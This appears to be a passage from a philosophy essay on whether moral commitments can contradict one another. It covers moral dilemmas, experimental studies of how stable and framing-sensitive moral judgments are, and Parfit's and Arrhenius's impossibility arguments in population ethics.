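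Real guilt isn't reliable evidence of wrongdoing either. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a careful driver kills a boy who sleds under his car. The driver isn't at fault, but he feels guilty, and most people would find it strange if he didn't.

W. D. Ross had already offered a way to explain these feelings without assuming a second binding duty. According to *When Worlds (moral & causal) Collide* (Carey, 2020), Ross introduced the idea of a prima facie duty in 1930, mainly to deal with conflicts of duty. A prima facie duty is one a person must fulfil unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The driver who comes upon an accident on her way to a promised lunch has a prima facie duty to keep her promise and another to help the injured. All things considered, only the duty to help binds her, so she does no wrong by missing lunch. Ross thought she should still make it up to her friend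 in some way.

In the two derivations, "ought" means "ought, all things considered". Ross would therefore deny line 1 or line 2, and both arguments would fail. He recognised several basic duties but didn't rank them in a fixed order. Preventing a serious injury matters more than keeping a trivial promise, but keeping a very important promise can matter more than preventing a slight injury. People have to weigh the duties in each case, and Ross's answer is least helpful when the duties are equally strong.

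### Marcus's card game

Ruth Marcus agreed with Williams that moral dilemmas are real, but she denied that they make a moral code inconsistent. Greenspan (1983) explains her view with the example of a doctor whose two patients need him equally. He ought to save each, though he can't save both, and more information about the patients wouldn't remove the conflict. But the rules that give him these duties are consistent by Marcus's definition, because in some possible world people can always obey them all.

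Marcus illustrated the definition with a card game in her 1980 essay *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*. Two players split a shuffled pack, and in each round both turn over their top card. The two rules are that black cards beat red cards and high cards beat low cards. If one player turns over a black ace and the other a red two, the ace wins under both rules. If both turn over red twos, neither rule applies and they play on. But if the cards are a red ace and a black two, the ace wins by rank and the two wins by colour, so the players are stuck.

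By Marcus's definition the rules are consistent, because the cards can fall in such a way that this never happens. Take a pack with only an ace and a two of each colour. The four cards can meet in three ways:

- The two aces meet and the two twos meet. Black wins both rounds.
- The two red cards meet and the two black cards meet. The ace wins both rounds.
- The black ace meets the red two, and the red ace meets the black two. The players get stuck on the second pair.

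With a full pack of 52 cards, the players get stuck in about six of the 26 rounds on average. But they could play a whole game without getting stuck, for instance if every black card were paired with a red card of the same rank.

The equations a + b = 4 and a + b = 5 differ from the card game because no values of a and b satisfy both. A closer match is a + b = 4 and a − b = 2, with the value of a fixed by something outside the equations. If a is 2, then b must be 2 to satisfy the first equation and 0 to satisfy the second. If a is 3, then b = 1 satisfies both. A value of a that leaves no solution is like an unlucky deal, and it doesn't show that the equations are inconsistent.

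Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, make this distinction exact for robots that plan their actions, such as one that delivers blood in a hospital. They describe a moral problem by a set of values, a starting situation and an account of what each possible action does. A moral conflict exists when no plan of any length satisfies all the values. It is a physical conflict if this is so from every possible starting situation, and a logical conflict if it is also so whatever the actions do. Three pairs of instructions for the robot illustrate the difference:

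| Conflict | Instructions | Circumstances | What would remove the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one situation only | Deliver the blood by noon; help any patient who has fallen | A patient has fallen just before noon | A different starting situation |
| Physical | Inspect the blood today; keep the box sealed all day | The robot can inspect the blood only by breaking the seal | A different way to inspect the blood, such as a scanner |
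| Logical | Inspect the blood today; do not inspect the blood today | Any | Only a change to the instructions |

The physical conflict depends on what this robot can do, since Grandi and colleagues treat its possible actions as its laws of nature. A set of rules is inconsistent in Marcus's sense only if it produces a logical conflict. Mary, Agamemnon and the doctor all face conflicts that would not have arisen in a different situation.

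Williams made a similar distinction. He said that the world, rather than logic, prevents a person in a moral conflict from fulfilling both duties. Agamemnon could have been both a good father and a good commander if no goddess had delayed his fleet. Williams contrasted him with a man who thinks he ought not to take part in any blood sport but also thinks he ought to go foxhunting. This man couldn't live up to his principles in any conceivable world.

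Williams doubted that the foxhunter raised any interesting questions of his own. But the foxhunter's commitments are the ones that resemble a + b = 4 and a + b = 5. Examples like Agamemnon's, however many there are, therefore can't by themselves show that moral principles are inconsistent in this sense.

### Is one possible world enough?

Marcus's definition wrongly counts some conflicting conditional rules as consistent. An example is the pair "if a stranger asks you the way, tell him" and "if a stranger asks you the way, do not tell him". Nobody can follow both when a stranger asks. But the rules are consistent under the definition, because everyone automatically obeys both in a world where no stranger asks the way. The definition of logical conflict in Grandi and colleagues has the same problem.

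We could close the gap by requiring a world where every rule applies at least once and people can still obey them all. The two rules about strangers fail this stricter test. The rules of the card game pass, because a black ace beats a red two under both of them. The duties to keep promises and to help the injured also pass, because the driver might come upon an accident and have time both to help and to get to lunch. Marcus's main conclusion therefore still holds under the stricter test.

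A harder objection is that people need rules that work in the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if he lies under oath. The two duties are compatible in a world where clients never commit perjury, but that does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath.

The objection shows that consistency isn't enough to make a moral code useful. Many philosophers want a theory to guide action by telling people which of their options are required, permissible or forbidden. A theory can fail at this by requiring two incompatible actions, or by giving no answer, which Thomas Hill calls a gap. Neither failure makes the rules contradict each other. But to a lawyer who must decide by tomorrow morning, it may make little difference whether her duties conflict in every possible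 situation or only in her own.

Marcus's definition doesn't answer the two derivations either. It applies to rules, but the derivations also rely on a fact about Mary's situation and some principles about duty. Monkman uses a test that takes all of these premises into account. On this test, a theory is inconsistent if applying it correctly leads to a contradiction. Suppose someone thinks that Mary ought, all things considered, to keep each promise, and also accepts agglomeration and "ought implies can". This person's rule about promises passes Marcus's test, but their commitments as a whole contradict each other as soon as two promises clash, so the person still has to give up at least one of them.

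Marcus argued that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that duties rarely conflict. For example, Mary could keep a diary, and a hospital could have a second doctor on call, but such measures would not help the foxhunter.

Alan Donagan, who argued against moral dilemmas, accepted that people can create them by their own wrongdoing, for example by making two promises they know they can't both keep. He saw no flaw in a moral theory that allows this, since people who obey the theory never face such dilemmas. Hill wants a moral theory to guide wrongdoers too, because people often do wrong and still need to know what to do next. Neither Donagan's allowance nor Marcus's advice covers someone who faces a conflict that she did nothing to create and couldn't have prevented.

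### Equal claims

The best-known example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which one of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. Philosophers call such a case symmetrical, because both duties come from the same rule, that a mother must protect her child. Ranking rules can't help, because only one rule is involved. Ross's weighing doesn't help either, because the two duties have equal weight.

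The rule passes Marcus's test, since mothers can usually protect both of their children. The difficult question is whether Sophie does wrong whatever she chooses. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues that she doesn't. On his view, when two conflicting prima facie duties are equally strong, a person's only duty all things considered is to fulfil one or the other. Sophie ought to save one of her children, and she fulfils this duty by saving either. She has no all-things-considered duty to save the elder in particular, or the younger, so both derivations start from false premises.

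Most people already think this way about the rescuer and the two drowning strangers. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) adds that choosing among equally needy people is no dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on the chooser's help, because failing to give someone a benefit isn't always wrong. But Sophie's children do have a particular claim on her, so this reason doesn't apply to her. She also has to do more than decide whom to help, because she must name a child for the guard to kill. Some philosophers find Brink's kind of answer less convincing when every option seems forbidden.

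Lisa Tessman goes further and argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable. Breaking one causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit elsewhere can make up for. If she is right and Sophie has such a duty to each child, Sophie does wrong whichever child she chooses. Brink can reply that Sophie's choice is terrible because of what she loses, but that only the guard does wrong. The example alone doesn't show which of them is right, since both can explain Sophie's anguish.

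Someone who agrees with Brink about Sophie can consistently accept both agglomeration and "ought implies can", but someone who agrees with Tessman has to reject at least one of them. A person who has never studied the question may well think that Sophie fails each child she doesn't save, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Anyone who holds all three beliefs without qualification is being inconsistent.

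## Do people's moral judgments contradict one another?

Psychologists have tested whether people hold inconsistent moral commitments by asking them the same moral questions a week apart, rewording the questions, changing their order, and checking long series of answers for contradictions. Many people give conflicting answers, but this doesn't always mean their commitments conflict.

Suppose a teacher asks a pupil what a + b equals. If he says 4 on Monday and 5 on Friday for no particular reason, psychologists would call the variation noise. If he says 4 whenever the question is in black ink and 5 whenever it is in red, they would call it a framing effect, because an irrelevant detail of the presentation changes his answer. But if he sees a + b = 4 and a + b = 5 side by side and still insists that both are true, he has two stable commitments that contradict each other. Only a stable contradiction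 would make a person's morality inconsistent in the way these two equations are. A pupil whose answers depend on the day or the ink may have no settled view.

### Asking the same question twice

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which someone could cause one death to save five lives. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed.

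The two sets of answers had an average correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues found the same figure. About half of the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint of the scale, meaning that the person changed sides on whether the agent should act. The share of ratings that crossed ranged from 8 per cent in a dilemma about a transplant to 20 per cent in one about gas. Just over half of the participants changed sides on at least one of the six dilemmas.

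Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of the participants a third time, again about a week later. People who had found good reasons for their new answers should have kept those answers. Instead, those who had reversed a judgment were more likely than others to change their answer the third time. About 16 per cent of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

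A low rate of error could produce results like these. Suppose everyone has a fixed view about each dilemma but marks the wrong side of the scale one time in 13. Two answers then disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 1/13 × 12/13 of the time, or about 14 per cent. When they disagree, the second answer is the wrong one half the time, and the third will then probably match the first. This model is probably too simple, because some people may have no fixed view about such far-fetched cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open how much of the variation is measurement error and how much is real instability.

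People's agreement with general moral statements doesn't seem to be much more stable than their judgments about cases. One widely used questionnaire measures how far people agree with statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. When people took it twice, the correlations between their first and second answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* directly compared agreement with such statements to judgments about dilemmas and found them about equally stable.

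This makes it easy to overcount contradictions. If each answer has a one-in-13 chance of being a slip, a person with perfectly consistent views has a 38 per cent chance of making at least one slip in six answers. A survey that asked each question only once could therefore make many consistent people look inconsistent.

### Changing the words or the order

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under Programme C, while Programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.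 Programmes A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, but 72 per cent of the first group chose A and only 22 per cent of the second chose C.

Each participant saw only one version, so nobody in the experiment gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 per cent of people (72 − 22) would have switched between the safe and the risky programme if they had read the other version. The share could be as high as 94 per cent if everyone who would choose C would also have chosen B.

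Some critics deny that such descriptions are equivalent. For example, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading A is better than C, so a person could consistently prefer A to B and D to C.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. In experiments that showed each version to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. On a question that divides people evenly overall, this is roughly the difference between 60 per cent agreeing under one wording and 40 per cent under the other. But journals are more likely to publish large effects than small ones, and correcting for this lowered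 the estimate to 0.22, or roughly 54 per cent against 46.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reviewed a smaller set of studies, many of them about the order in which people read the cases. Several used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. The table gives four of the results she collected.

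| Judgment | Order of cases | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend about a used car is worse than lying to a stranger | Stranger first, or friend first | 88%, or 66% |
| Turning the trolley is acceptable | Switch first, or Footbridge first | 94%, or 78% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable | Switch first, or Footbridge first | 46%, or 48% |
| Killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect (philosophers only) | Side-effect cases first, or cases of killing as a means first | 62%, or 46% |

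When the frame made a statistically significant difference, the gap between the two groups averaged about 20 percentage points. Demaree-Cotton inferred that about 80 per cent of people would have given the same answer under either frame. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference. As with the disease problem, a gap of 20 points shows only that at least 20 per cent would have answered differently under the other frame, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out.

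Order effects may arise partly because people try to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man may be reluctant to approve of turning the trolley, since both acts kill one person to save five. This would explain why reading Footbridge first lowers approval in Switch, but it doesn't explain why reading Switch first doesn't raise approval in Footbridge.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, even though philosophers know these cases well and are trained to spot inconsistencies. The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, as the last row of the table shows.

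In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce the effects of wording or order. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had stable opinions about them, were as susceptible as the rest. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed these findings.

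Fifteen seconds isn't much time for reflection, but the results count against the idea that expertise alone gives people stable moral judgments. They are weaker evidence that people hold contradictory commitments. Demaree-Cotton argues that someone who calls it wrong to turn the trolley commits herself to calling it wrong under any equivalent description. If a different wording would have led her to call it right, her way of forming judgments is inconsistent. But she holds only one of the two judgments and may never form the other.

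Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers must show both versions to the same people to measure the extent of the problem. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles reporting studies that did this, and these too showed clear framing effects on average. A participant who gives opposite answers to two equivalent descriptions has contradicted herself, at least if she accepts that the wording makes no moral difference. But she might not defend both answers after seeing them side by side.

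Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without supporting arguments. Demaree-Cotton replies that an intuition with an 80 per cent chance of staying the same when the frame changes may be reliable enough. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that a frame can change how strongly people hold an intuition even if it doesn't change their verdict. Whoever is right, unreliability is a poor argument for inconsistency, because a judgment that changes with the wording is barely a commitment, and a person can often give it up without much regret.

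### Trading lives in an imaginary war

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, found much more order in people's judgments. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that one country is certain to win. That country can fight the enemy's army, bomb enemy civilians to force an earlier surrender, or do some of each. Each civilian death saves more than one soldier.

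Participants chose the outcome they felt was morally right in 21 versions of the war, which differed in how many lives were at stake and how many soldiers each civilian death would save. They judged all 21 twice, once when neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, and once when either the civilians supported it or the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether a shopper's purchases fit a single ranking of goods. A person who picks X when she could have had Y reveals that she considers X at least as good as Y. She violates the axiom if her choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she considers X at least as good as Y, and also reveal that she considers Y better than X.

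Two wars from the paper can illustrate a violation. The table shows how many of the people at risk would survive under each option.

| | Spare all the civilians | Compromise | Save all the soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| War 1 | 4 million civilians | 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers | 6 million soldiers |
| War 2 | 2 million civilians | 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers | 7 million soldiers |

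Suppose a woman saves all the soldiers in War 1 but spares all the civilians in War 2. Her choices contradict each other:

1. In War 1 she chose 6 million soldiers over 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers.
2. Saving 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers is better than saving 2 million civilians alone.
3. So she ranks 6 million soldiers above 2 million civilians.
4. In War 2 she chose 2 million civilians over 7 million soldiers.
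5. Saving 7 million soldiers is better than saving 6 million.
6. So she ranks 2 million civilians above 6 million soldiers.

She sacrificed civilians when each death saved only 1.5 soldiers, but refused to when each would have saved 3.5. The derivation assumes transitivity, and that saving extra people without making anyone else worse off is an improvement.

A person judging 21 wars can commit up to 152 violations. The median was 61 for simulated participants who answered at random, and 45 for simulated participants who responded to the numbers as real participants did on average but were otherwise random. But between 71 and 78 per cent of the real participants had no violations, depending on who had wanted the war.

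Someone who always spares the civilians, or always saves the soldiers, can't violate the axiom, so the important results concern the people who compromised. About 71 per cent of participants compromised at least once. When neither side had wanted the war, 59 per cent of those who compromised had no violations. If everyone made one random slip in an otherwise perfect series, only 39 per cent would have none. Many of the violations could therefore have been slips.

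Participants also responded sensibly to consent. When their judgments changed between rounds, they usually accepted more deaths in a group that had wanted the war. About 69 per cent never accepted fewer deaths in such a group across the 21 wars, compared with less than 1 per cent of simulated participants.

### Absolute demands or values to weigh?

These results bear on a theory that, if true, would easily explain stable contradictions. The psychologist Joshua Greene holds that people have an automatic emotional response against killing, while slower reasoning leads them to favor saving the most lives. He and Fiery Cushman suggested that some dilemmas feel intractable because people's minds treat the conflicting responses as absolute demands. If people were absolutely committed to both demands, they would be in the same position as the pupil who insists on both equations.

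Most participants in the war experiment didn't treat the two values this way, since they sacrificed some civilians to save some soldiers. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that his theory still fails to explain how people could compromise so consistently over 21 wars. They think people have an intuitive system that weighs the values and picks the best available balance.

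Guzmán and colleagues also argue that conscious reasoning couldn't produce such consistent compromises, because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But a simple rule could produce them. Suppose someone always spares half of the civilians, and this option is always available. She will always pick the outcome with the largest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved, so she will never violate the axiom. Participants as a group didn't follow this rule, because they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, but the example shows that consistent choices don't require a complicated mental process.

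People can also make consistent choices while holding contradictory moral commitments. Someone could be consistent about when to sacrifice civilians, yet believe that killing innocent people is always wrong. The experiment wouldn't detect this contradiction, because it compared each participant's choices only with each other, not with that person's principles. It also required participants to choose one outcome in each war, even if they thought, as Tessman might, that every option was wrong.

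The experiment is also compatible with the evidence on framing. Guzmán and colleagues think people construct a new ranking for each situation, and most participants changed their judgments when the account of who had wanted the war changed. If wording can also affect the ranking, a person might be perfectly consistent across 21 scenarios described in terms of deaths, and across 21 described in terms of lives saved, but give different answers in the two series.

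### Looking for stable contradictions

None of these experiments shows that anyone holds stable commitments that contradict each other. To show that, researchers would have to ask the same person about each claim in an inconsistent set, point out the contradiction, let her qualify her answers, and ask again later.

In the trolley problem, many people approve of turning the trolley and condemn pushing the man. These judgments contradict each other only when combined with a third, that there is no morally relevant difference between the two acts. In their follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether it matters if the death is a means of saving the others or only a side effect, and whether it matters if the harm is done in a personal, face-to-face way. But a participant who thinks that neither matters may still see another difference, for example that turning the trolley redirects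 an existing danger, while pushing the man creates a new one.

Some research suggests that people hold inconsistent commitments without noticing. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite a 2015 study by Horne and colleagues, in which people who realised that one of their moral judgments conflicted with a principle they accepted sometimes changed the judgment. Their commitments had apparently been inconsistent until then, but changing the judgment removed the contradiction. People who keep the judgment may instead give up the principle or add an exception to it. Only those who keep both unchanged have the kind of contradiction that the equations illustrate.

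Such contradictions would matter most among firmly held convictions, but experiments on trolleys and imaginary diseases mostly test weaker opinions about strange cases. Demaree-Cotton notes that outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes, as they do about abortion. She expects the same of everyday moral convictions, though she grants that this needs testing. If she is right, framing affects people's firmest convictions less than it affects their answers in these experiments, but those convictions could still contradict one another, because a person can firmly hold several principles that can't all be true.

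## Can moral principles be proved inconsistent?

The best-known proofs that plausible moral principles contradict each other come from population ethics. Many of the field's principles for comparing populations seem obvious, but some small sets of them are inconsistent.

Most of the proofs involve the repugnant conclusion, which Derek Parfit named in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. This is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit couldn't accept this, but he found a strong argument for it, which he called the mere addition paradox.

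### The mere addition argument

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a short version of the argument. He uses numbers for welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below zero are worse than not existing. Dividing the populations in his example by 100,000 gives these three worlds, which are alike in everything except welfare:

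| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 101, and 990 more at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Z | The same 1,000 people as in A+, all at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

The argument that Z is better than A has three premises, in lines 1, 3 and 5:

1. Making everyone in a world better off, and adding people whose lives are worth living, makes the world better. (Benign addition)
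2. So A+ is better than A. (From 1, since the original ten each gain a point and the 990 added lives are worth living)
3. If two worlds contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better. (Non-anti-egalitarianism)
4. So Z is better than A+. (From 3)
5. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. (Transitivity)
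6. So Z is better than A. (From 2, 4 and 5)

The same steps work however many people A contains and however happy they are, so the premises imply the repugnant conclusion in general. Huemer accepts it but reports that most philosophers do not. Anyone who accepts the three premises and denies line 6 holds four inconsistent commitments, and giving up any one of them would make the other three consistent.

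The four commitments cover all possible populations, so the conflict between them doesn't depend on anyone's circumstances, unlike the clash between Mary's two promises. The commitments are inconsistent in the same way as the equations a + b = 4 and a + b = 5.

Benign addition is the premise critics attack most often. Huemer defends it by pointing out that everyone involved has reason to be glad of the change from A to A+. The original ten are better off, and the other 990 would rather live at level 1 than not live at all. Some philosophers, including Jan Narveson, doubt that we should count the interests of people who exist in only one of the two worlds. But if we ignore the 990, only the original ten matter, and they are better off in A+.

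Parfit's original version left the first ten people at 100. A critic could then say that A+ was not worse than A, but not better or equally good either. Huemer raises them to 101 to make this reply harder to defend.

Few people reject non-anti-egalitarianism. The move from A+ to Z raises total and average welfare, so it could make things worse only if equality itself were bad, which almost nobody believes.

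### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has published six theorems that derive similar contradictions, some from much weaker premises. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) presents the last of these. The theorem relies on a condition that rules out what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion, but it doesn't assume that the less extreme repugnant conclusion is false. The very repugnant conclusion is the claim that a population of people with excellent lives is worse than one in which any number of people suffer terribly, as long as enough other people have lives barely worth living.

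Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare must accept this. Suppose 1,000 people live in torment at −100 each, for a total of −100,000. If 33,667 other people live at 3 each, the overall total is 1,001, slightly more than World A's 1,000. Someone who gives more weight to suffering than to happiness could accept the repugnant conclusion but reject this result.

The theorem is that no ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions:

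- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.
- Non-Elitism: if one person drops to a slightly lower level, and enough worse-off people rise to that level, the result is at least as good as before.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: if one person loses slightly, and enough other people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living, the result is at least as good as before.
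- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those terrible lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

These conditions are easier to accept than Parfit's premises. Someone who thinks that adding people with barely good lives doesn't improve the world will reject benign addition. But she can accept Weak Non-Sadism, because it requires only that adding such people be at least as good as adding some number of people in torment. Non-Elitism doesn't require her to value equality, since the number of people who gain can be as large as she likes. And Weak Quality Addition doesn't require her to reject the repugnant conclusion.

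Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a much shorter proof. It compares six worlds. Each is at least as good as the next, and the last is at least as good as the first. In the table, lives at levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living.

| World | Who lives there | Comparison with the next world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone at 3 | Better than World 2, which has the same number of people, all worse off (Egalitarian Dominance) |
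| 2 | Everyone at 2 | At least as good as World 3, where a few people have much more but a great many have less (Non-Elitism, used repeatedly) |
| 3 | Some excellent lives, and a great many at 1 or 2 | At least as good as World 4, which has terrible lives in place of the barely good ones (Weak Non-Sadism) |
| 4 | The same excellent lives, and some terrible ones | At least as good as World 5, which has no terrible lives but fewer excellent ones (General Non-Extreme Priority, used repeatedly) |
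| 5 | Fewer excellent lives, and some at 3 | At least as good as World 6, which replaces some excellent lives with terrible ones and a great many at 3 (Weak Quality Addition) |
| 6 | Fewer excellent lives still, some terrible ones, and a great many at 3 | At least as good as World 1, which has no terrible lives but no excellent ones either (General Non-Extreme Priority, used repeatedly) |

If we follow the table from World 2 down to World 6 and back to World 1, transitivity implies that World 2 is at least as good as World 1. But World 1 is better than World 2, which is a contradiction.

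Applying Non-Elitism repeatedly can turn small losses into a large one. Suppose one person is at level 100 and a great many are at level 1. By Non-Elitism, she can drop to 99 if enough of the others rise to 99. Each person now at 99 can drop to 98 if enough of those still at 1 rise to 98, and so on until everyone is at 2. If the starting population is enormous, none of these steps makes the world worse, and nobody loses more than one level in a single step.

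Thomas also found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof and repaired it, but the repair requires a slightly stronger condition. Arrhenius's version of Weak Quality Addition allows the number of terrible lives, and how terrible they are, to depend on who else exists. In the repaired proof, the same number at the same level must work whoever else exists. Thomas thinks this change barely affects how plausible the condition is, though he admits that the difference between the two versions isn't easy to understand.

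### What the theorem assumes about welfare

The proof doesn't require exact measurements of welfare. Arrhenius assumes that some lives contain more welfare than others, that we can sometimes compare the welfare of different people, and that a population of any finite size could exist at any level of welfare. The proof allows for pairs of lives that can't be compared. He also points out that the theorem would hold even if we knew everything about everyone's welfare. Better information of this kind is the usual way to avoid Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences, but it wouldn't help here.

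A more controversial assumption is that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life down to a terrible one. Thomas suggests thinking of each step as the welfare someone gains by eating a gram of chocolate. Without this assumption, applying Non-Elitism repeatedly might never bring a person from an excellent life down to one barely worth living.

Some philosophers reject the assumption because they think some goods matter infinitely more than others. Suppose we describe each life by two numbers, the first for higher goods such as love and the second for comforts such as chocolate. We compare lives by the first number and use the second only to break ties. A life at (1, 0) is then better than a life at (0, 1,000,000). Taking away chocolate one gram at a time never turns a life with love into a life without it, because that requires a step from 1 to 0 in the first number, which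 is not a slight change on this view.

Philosophers call views like this lexical, after the way dictionaries order words by their first letter and then by their second. Baker, a philosopher at Princeton, notes that they are popular because they can avoid the repugnant conclusion while satisfying the conditions in Arrhenius's central theorem. His own argument against them concerns how good and bad lives can outweigh one another.

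Defenders of lexical views have to explain where the gap between higher and lower goods lies. Parfit once suggested that perhaps no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer replies that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, that other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to Enya. An infinite gap would have to fall between two neighbours in this series that seem nearly equal.

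Love may be a better candidate for a higher good than Mozart, but it too seems to come in degrees. A defender of higher goods can consistently insist that one of the steps between these degrees is enormous even though it seems slight, but she must then distrust her judgment about that step.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Huemer thinks we should instead distrust the feeling that A is better than Z, and he suggests several ways it could mislead us. When we imagine the two worlds, we may be asking which we would rather live in, and so ignoring how many people get to live at all. We may mistake a life at 2 for a life at −1, because it is hard to add up the good and bad in a whole life. We also can't picture the difference between a million people and a billion.

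People are bad at compounding small quantities too. Huemer asks readers to imagine folding a sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, in half 50 times. Most people guess the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. We might make a similar mistake when we judge that no number of barely good lives could be worth more than a million excellent ones.

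In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) replied to the point about large numbers that we can understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better, even if we can't imagine very large numbers. He is right, but being able to understand a belief is not a reason to think it true.

A better reply is that the argument works with small numbers. World Z has only 1,000 people, about as many as a large school, so anyone who still prefers A to Z isn't misled by the difficulty of imagining billions. Huemer's other explanations could still apply, especially that we may imagine lives at 3 as worse than they are.

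*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 researchers, including several who had spent decades on these problems. They agree that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They don't endorse the conclusion, and they disagree about why a theory need not avoid it. Some distrust the intuition against it, while others think the idea of a life barely worth living may be too unclear for anyone to evaluate the conclusion. They note that late in his career Parfit called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

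Some of the 29 argue that a theory with this implication might never recommend anything repugnant in practice, because the huge population may be impossible. This could justify restricting the principles to feasible populations. But the restriction wouldn't affect the example with 1,000 people, and its defenders would have to explain why a principle that holds for every feasible population fails for larger ones.

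Accepting the repugnant conclusion resolves the mere addition argument, but anyone who accepts it must still reject one of the five conditions in Arrhenius's theorem. Someone who ranks populations by total welfare, as Huemer does, must reject Weak Quality Addition and accept the very repugnant conclusion as well.

### Counting added lives differently

Other theories avoid the repugnant conclusion by denying that A+ is better than A. One ranks populations by average welfare, which is 100 for A, 2 for A+ and 3 for Z. Another subtracts a critical level from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the critical level is 10, a life at 100 contributes 90 and a life at 3 contributes −7, so the totals are 900 for A, −8,000 for A+ and −7,000 for Z. Both theories rank A first and A+ last.

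The average and critical-level theories have other implications that are hard to accept. Suppose we could add either one person at −1 or 990 people at 1 to World A. Adding the one person makes the average about 91, and adding the 990 makes it about 2. The average theory therefore ranks creating one person whose life is worse than nothing above creating 990 people who are glad to be alive. On the critical-level theory, 158 people at 3 are worse than 10 people in torment at −100, because their totals relative to the critical level are −1,106 and −1,100. Both theories violate Weak Non-Sadism.

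The average theory also makes the value of a new life depend on how happy strangers are. If we average over everyone who ever lives, whether having a child improves the world depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to the decision to have a child.

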